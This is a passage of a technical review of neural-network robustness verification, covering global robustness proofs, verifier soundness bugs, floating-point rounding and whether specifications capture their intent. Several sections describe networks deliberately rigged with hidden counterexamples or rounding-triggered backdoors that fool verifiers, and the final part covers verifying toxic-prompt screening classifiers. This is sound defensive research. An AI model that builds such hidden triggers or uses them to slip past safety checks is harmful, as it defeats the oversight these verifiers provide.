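The difficult part is describing the pairs of inputs. If both copies share all their unknowns, the inputs are always equal, and the check misses every pair of different inputs. If they share none, the description no longer limits how far apart the inputs can be. TwoSafe therefore combines shared and separate unknowns. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, each copy's value is 0.5, plus a shared unknown of up to 0.45 in either direction, plus its own unknown of up to 0.05 in either direction. This produces exactly the pairs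 that lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. When a bound is too loose, the tool splits the ranges of the unknowns rather than the input range, because splitting the input range would lose the pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

TwoSafe can also check a weaker, *symmetric* condition, which forbids a change of class only when the network is confident in both inputs. Like relaxed robustness, this condition suits a system that rejects every low-confidence answer or hands it over. In the one-input example with ε = 1.5, the symmetric condition lowers the threshold from 81.8 to 67.9 per cent, because two confident inputs of different classes must lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

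The next table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved for each network. TwoSafe tried at most five thresholds per network, with a limit of two hours. The HAR network uses 561 sensor readings to recognise activities such as walking.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Original condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC particles | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
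| HAR | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The 2024 tool ran out of memory on HAR, and most of the counterexamples it reported for LHC and ACAS Xu turned out to be false. Athavale and colleagues claim to handle networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could. That is true in comparison with their own 2024 tool, but VHAGaR had already found the exact margin for a network of 2,077 neurons with pixel changes of 0.05, though it works on one pair of classes at a time and ran on far more powerful machines. The distances here are also small. Most HAR inputs can range from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.001 is 0.05 per cent of the range. For ACAS Xu, the proof covers only a box in which three of the five inputs hardly vary, so "global" means "over the whole of that box".

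### Estimating robustness over realistic inputs

Meaningless inputs are less of a problem if researchers can model the meaningful ones. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic program, a generator that makes random choices and is fitted to examples, to produce 50 kinds of handwritten characters. The researchers sample characters from this program and estimate the share of each character's slightly altered versions that the classifier puts in a different class. A character counts as robust if this share is at most t. They then plot the percentage of robust characters for every value of t.

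The shares can be too small to measure by plain sampling. With 100,000 altered versions of each character, the researchers never saw a change of class that would let them estimate the curve at t = 10⁻¹⁰. So they approached the boundary in stages. They started with 200 altered versions, kept the 10% with the smallest margins, made varied copies of these that were no further from the boundary, and repeated the process. Each stage cut the remaining probability to about a tenth, so ten stages reached about 10⁻¹⁰.

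Even this takes too long to do for every character. In the largest run, Li and colleagues did it for 60 of the 800 characters and used a straight-line fit to predict the rest from the average and spread of their margins. The run took less than two hours on a desktop computer. They found that 95.0 per cent of characters were robust at t = 10⁻⁵, 86.4 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5 per cent at 10⁻¹⁵.

This is a statistical estimate, not a proof for every input. Sampling theory can bound the error of plain sampling with a chosen probability, but not errors in the straight-line fit or the model of handwriting. A "robust" character may also still have adversarial examples. Li and colleagues accept this because added noise can protect against very rare ones. Without that defence, their rarity under random changes is weak protection, because an attacker searches for them deliberately. The curve does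 have one advantage over the proofs, since it directly gives a share of realistic inputs.

### How many inputs clear the threshold

A proof above a threshold can be correct even if no input reaches that threshold. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) checks for this directly in networks whose neurons are logic gates such as AND and OR. After each search for the lowest safe threshold, it tests whether any valid input could produce that confidence. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, no valid input could produce it once the permitted changes were large enough.

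The German Credit result may be another case. Athavale and colleagues describe that network as robust "for all input distances" when its confidence is at least 0.75. Taken literally, this claim applies to every pair of possible applicants. If the network had a confidence above 0.75 for even one applicant, it would have to put all the others in the same class. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that it assigns applicants to both classes, so no applicant could have a confidence above 0.75. However, the tested distances stop at 1, which may not span every input's full range. The guarantee might therefore still cover some applicants, but the paper doesn't report how many.

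They acknowledge that a network with low confidence passes trivially, and they treat this as a calibration problem. Better calibration would not necessarily help, because a well-calibrated classifier is often unsure on a hard task. The German Credit network is right 71 per cent of the time, so if it were calibrated, its average confidence would also be about 71 per cent, which is below the certified threshold.

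A low threshold doesn't show that a guarantee covers much, either. Doubling both logits in the one-input example raises the lowest safe threshold for ε = 1 from 73.1 to 88.1 per cent, but the guarantee covers exactly the same inputs as before. What matters is how many real inputs lie above the threshold. Suppose an engineer has two sign classifiers, each with a proof for the same ε, and runs both on 10,000 photographs from the cars that will use them:

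| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold | 80% | 95% |
| Photographs above it | 900 | 7,200 |
| Of those, classified correctly | 880 | 7,130 |
| Stop signs above it, out of 500 | 4 | 310 |

Network A has the lower threshold, but its guarantee covers only 9 per cent of the photographs and almost no stop signs, while Network B's covers 72 per cent. The sampling error on either share is less than one percentage point, far too small to explain the difference. Both guarantees also cover some mistakes, including 70 of B's, and these are as stable under small changes to the photograph as the correct answers are.

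Anyone who offers a guarantee of this kind should therefore report the share of inputs above the threshold, for each class and on data from the intended use. The operator can keep measuring this share after deployment, since the system computes the confidence anyway. If the share falls from 72 to 30 per cent in fog, the proof still holds but applies to fewer than half as many photographs. A rising share isn't necessarily an improvement, because networks can also assign very high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

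## Checking that the proof holds for the classifier as deployed

All the guarantees so far apply to a mathematical function with one set of weights, exact arithmetic and inputs in the form the network receives. The classifier in a car differs slightly from that function, because software crops and rescales the camera's picture, a converter has rewritten the network for the car's processor, and the processor rounds after almost every addition and multiplication. The proof carries over to the car only if the combined effect of these steps is smaller than the margin and the verifier was right.

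| Assumption | How it can fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The network receives inputs from the set in the proof | preprocessing changes their scale or content | make preprocessing part of the verified network; compare the numbers that reach the first layer |
| The converted model computes the same function | a converter or runtime reads a layer differently | run both versions on the same inputs and compare logits |
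| The weights are those in the proof | quantization changes them | verify the quantized network |
| Rounding is harmless | the error exceeds the margin | bound the error and subtract it |
| The order of operations doesn't matter | new hardware, libraries or batch sizes change the sums | fix the environment, or use a bound that holds for every order |
| The verifier's verdict is right | its code has a bug | test it on known answers; demand a proof that another program can check |

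### Preprocessing, conversion and quantization

Many networks expect pixel values that have been rescaled by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 2/255 in the picture becomes 8/255 at the network's input. Verifying the network alone for changes of 2/255 therefore covers changes of only 0.5/255 in the picture. Making the rescaling the first layer of the verified network and stating the allowed inputs in the picture's own units fixes this. An engineer can then send the same raw camera files through the verification setup and the car's software, and check that the numbers reaching the rest of the network are identical, as they should be.

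Conversion is a risk because two programs can read the same ONNX file differently. In the 2026 competition, some tools returned counterexamples with network outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, which the organisers used to run the networks. Ladner and colleagues discarded the reported outputs and recomputed them all. Comparing the logits of the original and converted models on a few thousand inputs should expose most misread layers, but it doesn't bound the difference on other inputs, so verifying the converted file is safer.

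*Quantization* stores the weights, and often the values between layers, with fewer bits to save memory and time. This produces a different network, even if all later arithmetic is exact. The earlier two-ReLU example had the margin ReLU(z + 0.5) − ReLU(z) + 0.1, with a minimum of 0.1. Rounding its weights and constants to the nearest multiple of 0.25 changes only the last constant, from 0.1 to 0. The margin is then zero for every z up to −0.5, so it is no longer always positive, as required. Real quantization uses finer steps, but a proof for the original weights doesn't cover the new ones.

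### How wrong verdicts come to light

Competition organisers find wrong verdicts mostly by comparing tools, which works only if some tool finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues describe a set of vision transformers in the 2023 competition for which no tool found a counterexample. Marabou reported a proof for every instance, and the organisers later traced these unsound results to problems with an external solver.

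SoundnessBench, the collection of rigged networks described at the start, provides known answers instead. Zhou and colleagues hid the counterexamples from attacks because verifiers usually begin with an attack, and if it succeeds, the code that constructs proofs never runs. They also included ordinary inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume that every claim was false. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 19 of the 20 rigged regions on two vision transformers, and for all ten rigged regions on a network that uses the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. Marabou's developers suspect that its connection to the solver Gurobi caused the errors, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version made no false claim on the tanh network and no longer supports vision transformers.

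The bug that gave α,β-CROWN nine false proofs out of nine produced only six when the tool split input ranges instead of neurons, so users should test a verifier with the settings they will rely on. SoundnessBench's networks have at most 75 inputs, so it can't rule out bugs that appear only in large networks. It also can't rule out bugs in layer types it lacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use the same training method to plant counterexamples in networks of their own. In the version of SoundnessBench used in the 2025 competition, every instance has a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treat any reported proof as a likely bug. However, competitors know this in advance, so the benchmark no longer hides which instances have counterexamples.

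Ladner and colleagues also publish a 2026 count for each tool under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE means counterexample. The count is 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. It includes both false proofs, which can lead to an unsafe classifier being deployed, and reported violations without a valid counterexample, which mostly waste time. The organisers credited Agate with no violations, so most of its 955 entries are probably missing counterexamples. The other five tools have no entries, but they may have made errors that nobody caught.

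A counterexample can be doubtful if it lies close to the edge of the input set or the decision boundary. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small tolerance, but this changes the problem. In the stop-sign example, the brightness t runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so a requirement of δ = 0.4999 holds. An input tolerance of 0.0001 also allows t = 1.0001, where the margin is 0.49975, which is too small to meet the requirement. One tool could then correctly prove the requirement while another received credit for refuting it.

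In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its conditions exactly, and they ran every submitted input in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. A counterexample invalidated another tool's proof only if the resulting output also violated the requirement exactly. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, and the tool that claimed a proof kept its points. Two contradictory verdicts could therefore still both score, but a borderline counterexample could no longer cause a correct proof to be marked wrong. The reference run is also subject to rounding, and for a deployed classifier the run on the actual device is the one that matters.

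### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, and some verifiers now make their proofs checkable too. For the two-ReLU network, a proof record could state the split at z = 0 and the linear bound on each half. A checker would confirm that the halves cover the whole range and recompute the two minimums, 0.1 and 0.6. It wouldn't have to search for the split or tune any slopes, so it could be a much smaller program than the verifier. According to Zhou and colleagues, methods for making proofs checkable are tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proof records in the competition as a long-term goal.

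The code for the Lipschitz check is short enough to verify directly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal statement of what it must do. They based their certifier on GloRo Nets and found serious flaws in the GloRo Nets code that Leino and colleagues had published.

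One bug made the published code compute far too small a Lipschitz constant when a network had very small weights in one layer and very large ones in the next. Tobler and colleagues triggered it by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer of a digit classifier and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images that it had certified. Another bug made the code certify any output whose logits were all equal, at any radius. Rounding could also produce a Lipschitz constant of zero.

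The code had a flaw in its method as well. It estimated each layer's largest singular value with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and approaches the true value from below. A Lipschitz bound must not be too low. Tobler and colleagues use *Gram iteration* instead, which multiplies the matrix by its own transpose. Each round squares the largest singular value. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is never below that value, and taking further roots undoes the squaring. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, the true value is 2:

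| Rounds | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

The difference was small on normally trained networks. At a radius of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74 per cent of the digit images and the old code certified 95.76 per cent. The results that Leino and colleagues reported are therefore probably close to right, even though their code couldn't guarantee them. The verified program uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own arithmetic. This makes preparation slow, taking 20 minutes for a clothing classifier and many hours for CIFAR-10, but each output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

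Users of this certifier still have to trust Dafny, its compiler, and three standard mathematical facts that the researchers assumed without a machine-checked proof: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of singular values. The formal description covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. The most important remaining assumption is that the deployed network uses exact arithmetic, as the certifier does.

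### When the running network rounds

Single precision, the most common format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The next number it can represent after 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) is 2²⁴ + 2, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1 in either order. Parallel processors often determine the order of operations themselves, and it can vary from run to run.

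In 2020, Jia and Rinard searched for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary and showed that rounding can make complete verifiers fail. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited rounding inside the verifier's own solver. Interval methods can avoid this second problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that those methods still describe the network as it would run in exact arithmetic. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. They call it *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the network can produce in its deployment environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and all possible orders of operations. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't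 make it practically sound unless the deployed network uses exact arithmetic too.

They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the running network's format, rounding and order exactly. If the network can add numbers in any order, interval arithmetic can fail on a simple sum. Suppose a single-precision program adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. From left to right, the result is 512. If the program starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding and the final result is 0. An interval calculation from left to right gives a range that contains only 512. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't solve the problem in general, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. CROWN and zonotopes can fail in the same way, because on a plain sum they reduce to much the same interval calculation.

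To test real tools, Szász and colleagues built five versions of a digit classifier, each with a hidden part that changes the network's answers when such a sum comes out differently. Two versions react to the number format and three to the order of operations. Each was 98.11 per cent accurate in normal operation and 0.11 per cent accurate when triggered. In one version, processing ten images at a time instead of one switched the hidden behaviour on or off in three of the four combinations of software and hardware tried. Another version behaved the same in all eight environments, but the researchers argue that a verifier should still flag it, since nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system may use.

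They ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are both parts of α,β-CROWN. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images. All eight failed on format changes. On the order-sensitive networks, all eight failed on the hardest and passed on the easiest. DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two refined versions also passed on the remaining order-sensitive network, apparently because their intervals happened to be wide enough or their additions happened to be in a different order.

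These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result doesn't show how often rounding breaks a guarantee for an honestly trained network. It matters most to a buyer who receives the weights from someone else. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that is sound in practice. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment, ideally a fixed order of operations, which the verifier would have to follow in every detail. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and so can put a known limit on a quantized network's rounding error.

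### Charging the rounding error to the margin

Another way is to bound the rounding error for every order at once, which avoids having to predict the exact order. Murray (2026) does this for Lipschitz certificates in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He first asked whether it is necessary, since those certificates are already cautious. On three normally trained networks, he found false certificates from the verified certifier only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

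Murray then added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network, but on a computer the large values cause large rounding errors, which remain after the constants cancel. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33 per cent, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. He also refuted 204 certificates for the clothing classifier and 370 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The certifier's formal description excludes added constants, so strictly speaking its proof doesn't cover these networks. However, added constants don't affect a network's Lipschitz constant, so a certifier extended to allow them would have the same flaw.

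No Lipschitz constant can cover rounding, because a rounded output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and handles rounding separately. For each rival class, his check requires

(computed margin at x) − L·ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0.

Here L limits how fast the exact margin can change. E_x is an upper bound on the rounding error in the margin at x itself, and E_ball is one that holds for every input within ε. The check needs both because it starts from the computed margin at x, passes to the exact one, moves to another input and then returns to a computed margin there. The error bound grows from one layer to the next as

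D_new = α·D_old + β,

where α is slightly above the layer's largest singular value and β is the layer's own rounding error, which is proportional to the size of the values it handles. This is why the check refuses every image on the altered networks.

The bound on the rounding error in each sum is roughly the number of terms, times 2⁻²⁴ for single precision, times the sum of their absolute values. It holds whatever order the terms are added in. For the sum of 512 ones and two huge numbers, the bound is about 1,028. The exact value is 512, so the range of possible results includes the 0 that the interval calculation missed. Using a loose bound avoids having to find the worst order, but fewer images can be certified. The table gives certified accuracy in single precision. The last column uses an additional run in double precision to measure part of the error at each image.

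| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding charged | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| clothing | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The last two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size doesn't explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. The rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the characters. Allowing for rounding caused no loss on any network in double precision, but in half precision, with 11 binary digits, the check certified nothing. ERAN was the only other public tool Murray found that handles networks of this size and accounts for rounding. Its figure for CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent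 in single precision, even in a set-up that undercounted its rounding.

Murray's theory assumes standard rounding, but he found that TensorFlow departs from it by replacing extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. An extended version of the theory covers this with almost no penalty, but it doesn't cover specialised processor routines or reduced-precision accelerators. He proved the main results in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, assuming standard facts about matrix norms. The certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has verified. Murray used AI tools throughout, including for the formal proofs. Rocq checks those proofs whoever wrote them, but a person still has to judge whether the theorems state the right thing.

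### Leaving room in the margin

The same idea works for any method if we subtract twice the largest possible rounding error in a logit from the proved margin. If rounding can shift each logit by up to 0.001 anywhere in the admissible set, the winning class's logit could be 0.001 too low and a rival's 0.001 too high, so the deployed classifier's margin could be 0.002 smaller than the proved one. A proved margin of 0.5 would still be at least 0.498, but a proved margin of 0.0001 could become −0.0019, and the classifier could choose another class.

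A user who needs a margin of δ on the device should therefore ask the verifier to prove δ + 2e, where e is the largest possible shift of one logit. The query has to include this allowance from the start, because a verdict of "proved" for δ = 0 doesn't show whether the smallest margin is 0.0001 or 0.5. With ten classes and a required confidence of 80 per cent, the target margin rises only from about 3.584 to 3.586. A Lipschitz certificate that starts from the device's own logits needs an allowance of 4e, for the same reason that Murray's check has two error terms.

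The value of e should come from a proved bound where one is available. Otherwise an engineer can estimate it by running the device and a double-precision copy on many inputs, taking the largest difference between their logits and multiplying it by a safety factor. This method would have exposed Murray's altered networks, whose rounding errors were about a million times the normal size. It could miss the order-sensitive networks that Szász and colleagues built, because these behave normally until the hardware, the software or the batch size changes. Anyone who relies on such an estimate should repeat it after every such change.

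## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A classifier can pass every check in the previous section and still do the wrong thing, because the formal requirement may not express what its author wanted. The concern in the Verified AI programme was missing specifications, but a wrong one is harder to notice. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) distinguishes the soundness of a verifier from *fidelity*, which is how well the formal statement captures the informal requirement. An organisation can review and approve a formal statement, but Tan calls this approval "a recorded act, not a proof of its fidelity". A verifier can't check fidelity either, because it receives only the formal statement.

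### Admissible inputs that belong to another class

A norm-ball specification assumes that people would give every input in the ball the same label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program looked for a similar image of a different digit and changed the original towards it, by at most ε in any pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a digit other than the original.

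| Images | People agreed on a new digit |
|---|---|
| unaltered | 0% |
| altered by program, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| altered by hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| altered by program, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| altered by hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.4 can turn black into 0.4 and white into 0.6. At ε = 0.5, the box around every image would contain the same plain grey picture, so no classifier could be certified on images of two different digits.

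Another group had published a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a radius of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96 of the 100 images altered by program, but its label matched the people's on only 63. On the hand-altered images, the labels matched 12 per cent of the time. The 13 per cent of test images without a certificate are too few to explain the mismatch. The proof correctly shows that the network keeps its class throughout the box, but that class is wrong for many images in the box. Requiring a larger margin would make matters worse, because the certificate would then guarantee that the network is confident in the wrong class on those images.

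Networks given ordinary training made fewer of these errors. An undefended network agreed with people on 51 per cent of the program's successful changes at 0.4, compared with 8 per cent for one of the most robust networks. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained for large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the digits in the dataset are centred and cleaned up, and images like the altered ones hardly occur. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the label only in that dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 there and survives changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a shape an 8.

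A better measure of distance won't solve this in general. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

On colour photographs, most certified sets are still too small for this failure. The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, while Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. They also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph at an L2 distance of 19, whereas the largest smoothing radius reported earlier was 3. Small objects are an exception. Repainting a distant sign of 5 × 5 pixels could mean changing its 75 colour values by 0.3 each, an L2 distance of only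 2.6.

### A set too small to matter

Shrinking the set can avoid changed labels, but the guarantee may then cover almost nothing. In MetaRoom, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the camera shifts by at most 0.00001 metres in either direction. A robot moving at one metre per second crosses that range in 20 microseconds. Covering ten centimetres of its path would take 5,000 such sets laid end to end, each with its own proof.

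The certified camera turns are just as small, at up to 0.00025 degrees either way. If the 56-pixel-wide pictures span 60 degrees, a turn of that size moves the scene by about 1/4,300 of a pixel. Covering turns of up to 5 degrees either way at each of the 5,000 positions would take 100 million proofs in total.

None of this is a flaw in MetaRoom as a test of verifiers, and its designers call the radii tiny, but it is a problem when someone describes the result as robustness to camera motion. It helps to compare the certified shift with the disturbance the device will actually meet. If the camera's mount vibrates by a millimetre, the certified shift is a hundred times too small.

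### Boxes of numbers that stand for sentences

With text, even seeing what the set contains is hard, because the classifier receives each sentence only as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Most points in a box of embeddings don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can translate a box back into the sentences that fall inside it. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch the *embedding gap*.

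Some of the same researchers built safeNLP, the text benchmark described earlier, from such boxes. Its two classifiers recognise medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A chatbot could pass such questions to a tightly controlled system instead of answering them freely. The researchers drew boxes around known questions, tried to prove that the classifier recognises everything inside, and generated rewordings to see how many fell into the boxes. The table gives results for an ordinary network and the verifier ERAN.

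| Boxes | Identity: proved | Identity: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cubes, radius 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| cubes, radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| drawn around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes have by far the highest proof rates but are nearly useless, because for medical questions they contain only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Boxes drawn around rewordings do better, and special training improves the results further. In the best later experiment, Marabou proved 73.5 per cent of the medical boxes, and the proved boxes contained 70.6 per cent of the rewordings. For questions about identity, both figures were about 22 per cent.

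A box may also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna for some of the rewordings, and it turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. Two people checked a sample of 290 reworded sentences of all kinds. For Vicuna's versions of the identity questions, one judged the label wrong in 20 per cent and the other in 24 per cent, though they often disagreed about which ones.

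Casadio and colleagues also counted the boxes that contain a sentence from the other class, and found at most 3 in 3,400. The count covers only sentences derived from the other class in the dataset, so it leaves out rewordings that changed class, although the boxes were drawn to include them. Each box is based on 16 rewordings, about five of them from Vicuna. If a fifth of Vicuna's rewordings were wrong and the errors fell at random, two thirds of the boxes would contain at least one wrong rewording.

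The researchers reduced this risk by discarding rewordings whose embeddings pointed in a very different direction from the original's. With one embedding model, this removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of the identity questions. But the filter relies on the embeddings whose quality is in doubt, and the researchers note that it passed far more sentences than the human ratings justified.

How much a wrong sentence in the box matters depends on what the box is used for. An extra harmless question causes a little inconvenience if the box stands for questions that need special handling, but if it stands for questions that are safe to answer, the classifier is proven to let through any dangerous question inside it.

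### Wrong labels

Most specifications take the right class from a dataset, so a proof around a mislabelled photograph certifies the wrong answer. The photograph counts as a success in certified accuracy if the network repeats the error, and as a failure if the network is right. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 test labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, a certified accuracy of 66 per cent could be off by up to one point in either direction. This is a small error in the average, but if all 100 wrong labels were in one class, they would affect a tenth of that class's test images.

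The reliability of labels varies greatly between tasks. The people in Tramèr and colleagues' study agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. Labels for identity questions are much less clear. In the identity dataset, "are robot you you a" is labelled as not asking about identity because it is ungrammatical, but a scrambled version of a real question could look almost the same. Casadio and colleagues suggest that such labels may explain why they found sentences from the other class only in the identity boxes. An expert had labelled the medical questions, and none of the medical boxes contained a sentence from the other class.

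### High confidence in wrong answers

People who read a requirement of 80 per cent confidence may take it for an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the classifier is well *calibrated*, that reading is correct on average. To measure calibration, an engineer runs the classifier on labelled photographs, groups them by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose 800 photographs have an average confidence of 0.98 and 760 of the answers are correct, while 200 have an average of 0.70 and 130 are correct. The gaps are 0.03 and 0.05. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.034 here.

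A common repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by a constant T chosen on separate examples. It never changes the winning class, and a proved margin in the original logits remains valid, but the confidence that this margin guarantees changes. With ten classes and T = 2, the margin needed to guarantee 80 per cent confidence doubles from 3.58 to 7.17. An engineer should therefore calibrate the classifier before converting a confidence threshold into a margin.

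Calibration describes an average over data like the test data, whereas a margin guarantee concerns the worst input in a set. A classifier can be well calibrated on ordinary photographs and still give a wrong answer with near-total confidence on an altered one. The road-sign network that read an 80 as a 120 with 99.99 per cent confidence is an extreme example.

On unfamiliar data, a network's average confidence can also stop matching its accuracy. One of the road-sign networks that Ladner and colleagues describe was trained on German signs. It classified 96.5 per cent of German test signs correctly, but only 88.2 per cent of Belgian and 81.5 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the Belgian and Chinese tests included only classes that also exist in the German set. If it was well calibrated on German signs, it was overconfident on Chinese ones unless its average confidence fell by 15 percentage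 points.

A large margin is not evidence that an input resembles the training data, because the margin can grow without limit as inputs move away from that data. In the stop-sign example, the logits are linear in the brightness t, and the proof covers t from −1 to 1. At t = 10 the logits would be −1.0 for "stop", 6.5 for "yield" and 21.0 for "speed limit", which gives "speed limit" a confidence of 99.99995 per cent. In any ReLU network, beyond some distance in a given direction, no ReLU switches any more and every logit follows a straight line. Unless the two steepest lines have the same slope, the margin of the top class then keeps growing. Pixels have a maximum value, which limits the effect for images, but some sensor readings have no maximum.

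### Where specifications come from

Specifications based on physical law are the easiest to defend. The ten properties of ACAS Xu concern physical quantities, so an engineer can dispute them without knowing anything about the networks. They still depend on facts outside the specification, such as whether the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly. Tan cites Zave and Jackson, who argued in 1997 that meeting a specification satisfies the requirement only if such facts about the world also hold.

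Physical law may also justify only part of the specification. Another benchmark in the competition checks a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid. One output condition, which follows from physics, requires the net power at each node to match the flows in the lines connected to it. But the designers chose the size of the input changes and how much violation to tolerate by testing how easily an attack could find a failure, and they acknowledge that the changes don't exactly match physical laws.

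Regulation leaves a similar gap. A law can require a chatbot to say it is a machine when a user asks, but someone still has to decide which sentences count as asking. Casadio and colleagues wonder whether "what is your favorite food" should count.

*Human performance* suits tasks such as reading road signs, where the aim is to match what people see. The set can then include every change that doesn't alter people's answers. Finding those changes takes experiments with people, which require a lot of work. Tramèr and colleagues collected 4,000 judgements to label a few hundred digits, and such answers apply only to the images shown. *Labelled data* takes much less work to obtain, but each label describes a single point, so the engineer still has to choose how far from that point the label holds.

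*Generative models* can describe changes that no formula captures, but using one means trusting another network. In one benchmark, a generator produces a picture for a stated distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the two distances must roughly match. If both networks have learned the same wrong relationship between pictures and distances, the two distances can match perfectly and the error goes undetected. Another benchmark uses two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 to represent changes in an aircraft's surroundings, and an engineer can't look up what weather a value of −0.8 represents.

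A specification can also come from the classifier's own internal values. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers that screen prompts for toxic content. They recorded the values that reach each classifier's last layer for 10,000 toxic prompts, drew boxes around those values, and required every point in a box to score as toxic. The last layer computes a weighted sum and applies an increasing function to it, so the whole box meets the requirement if its lowest-scoring corner does. Every specification failed this check, whether it used one box or several.

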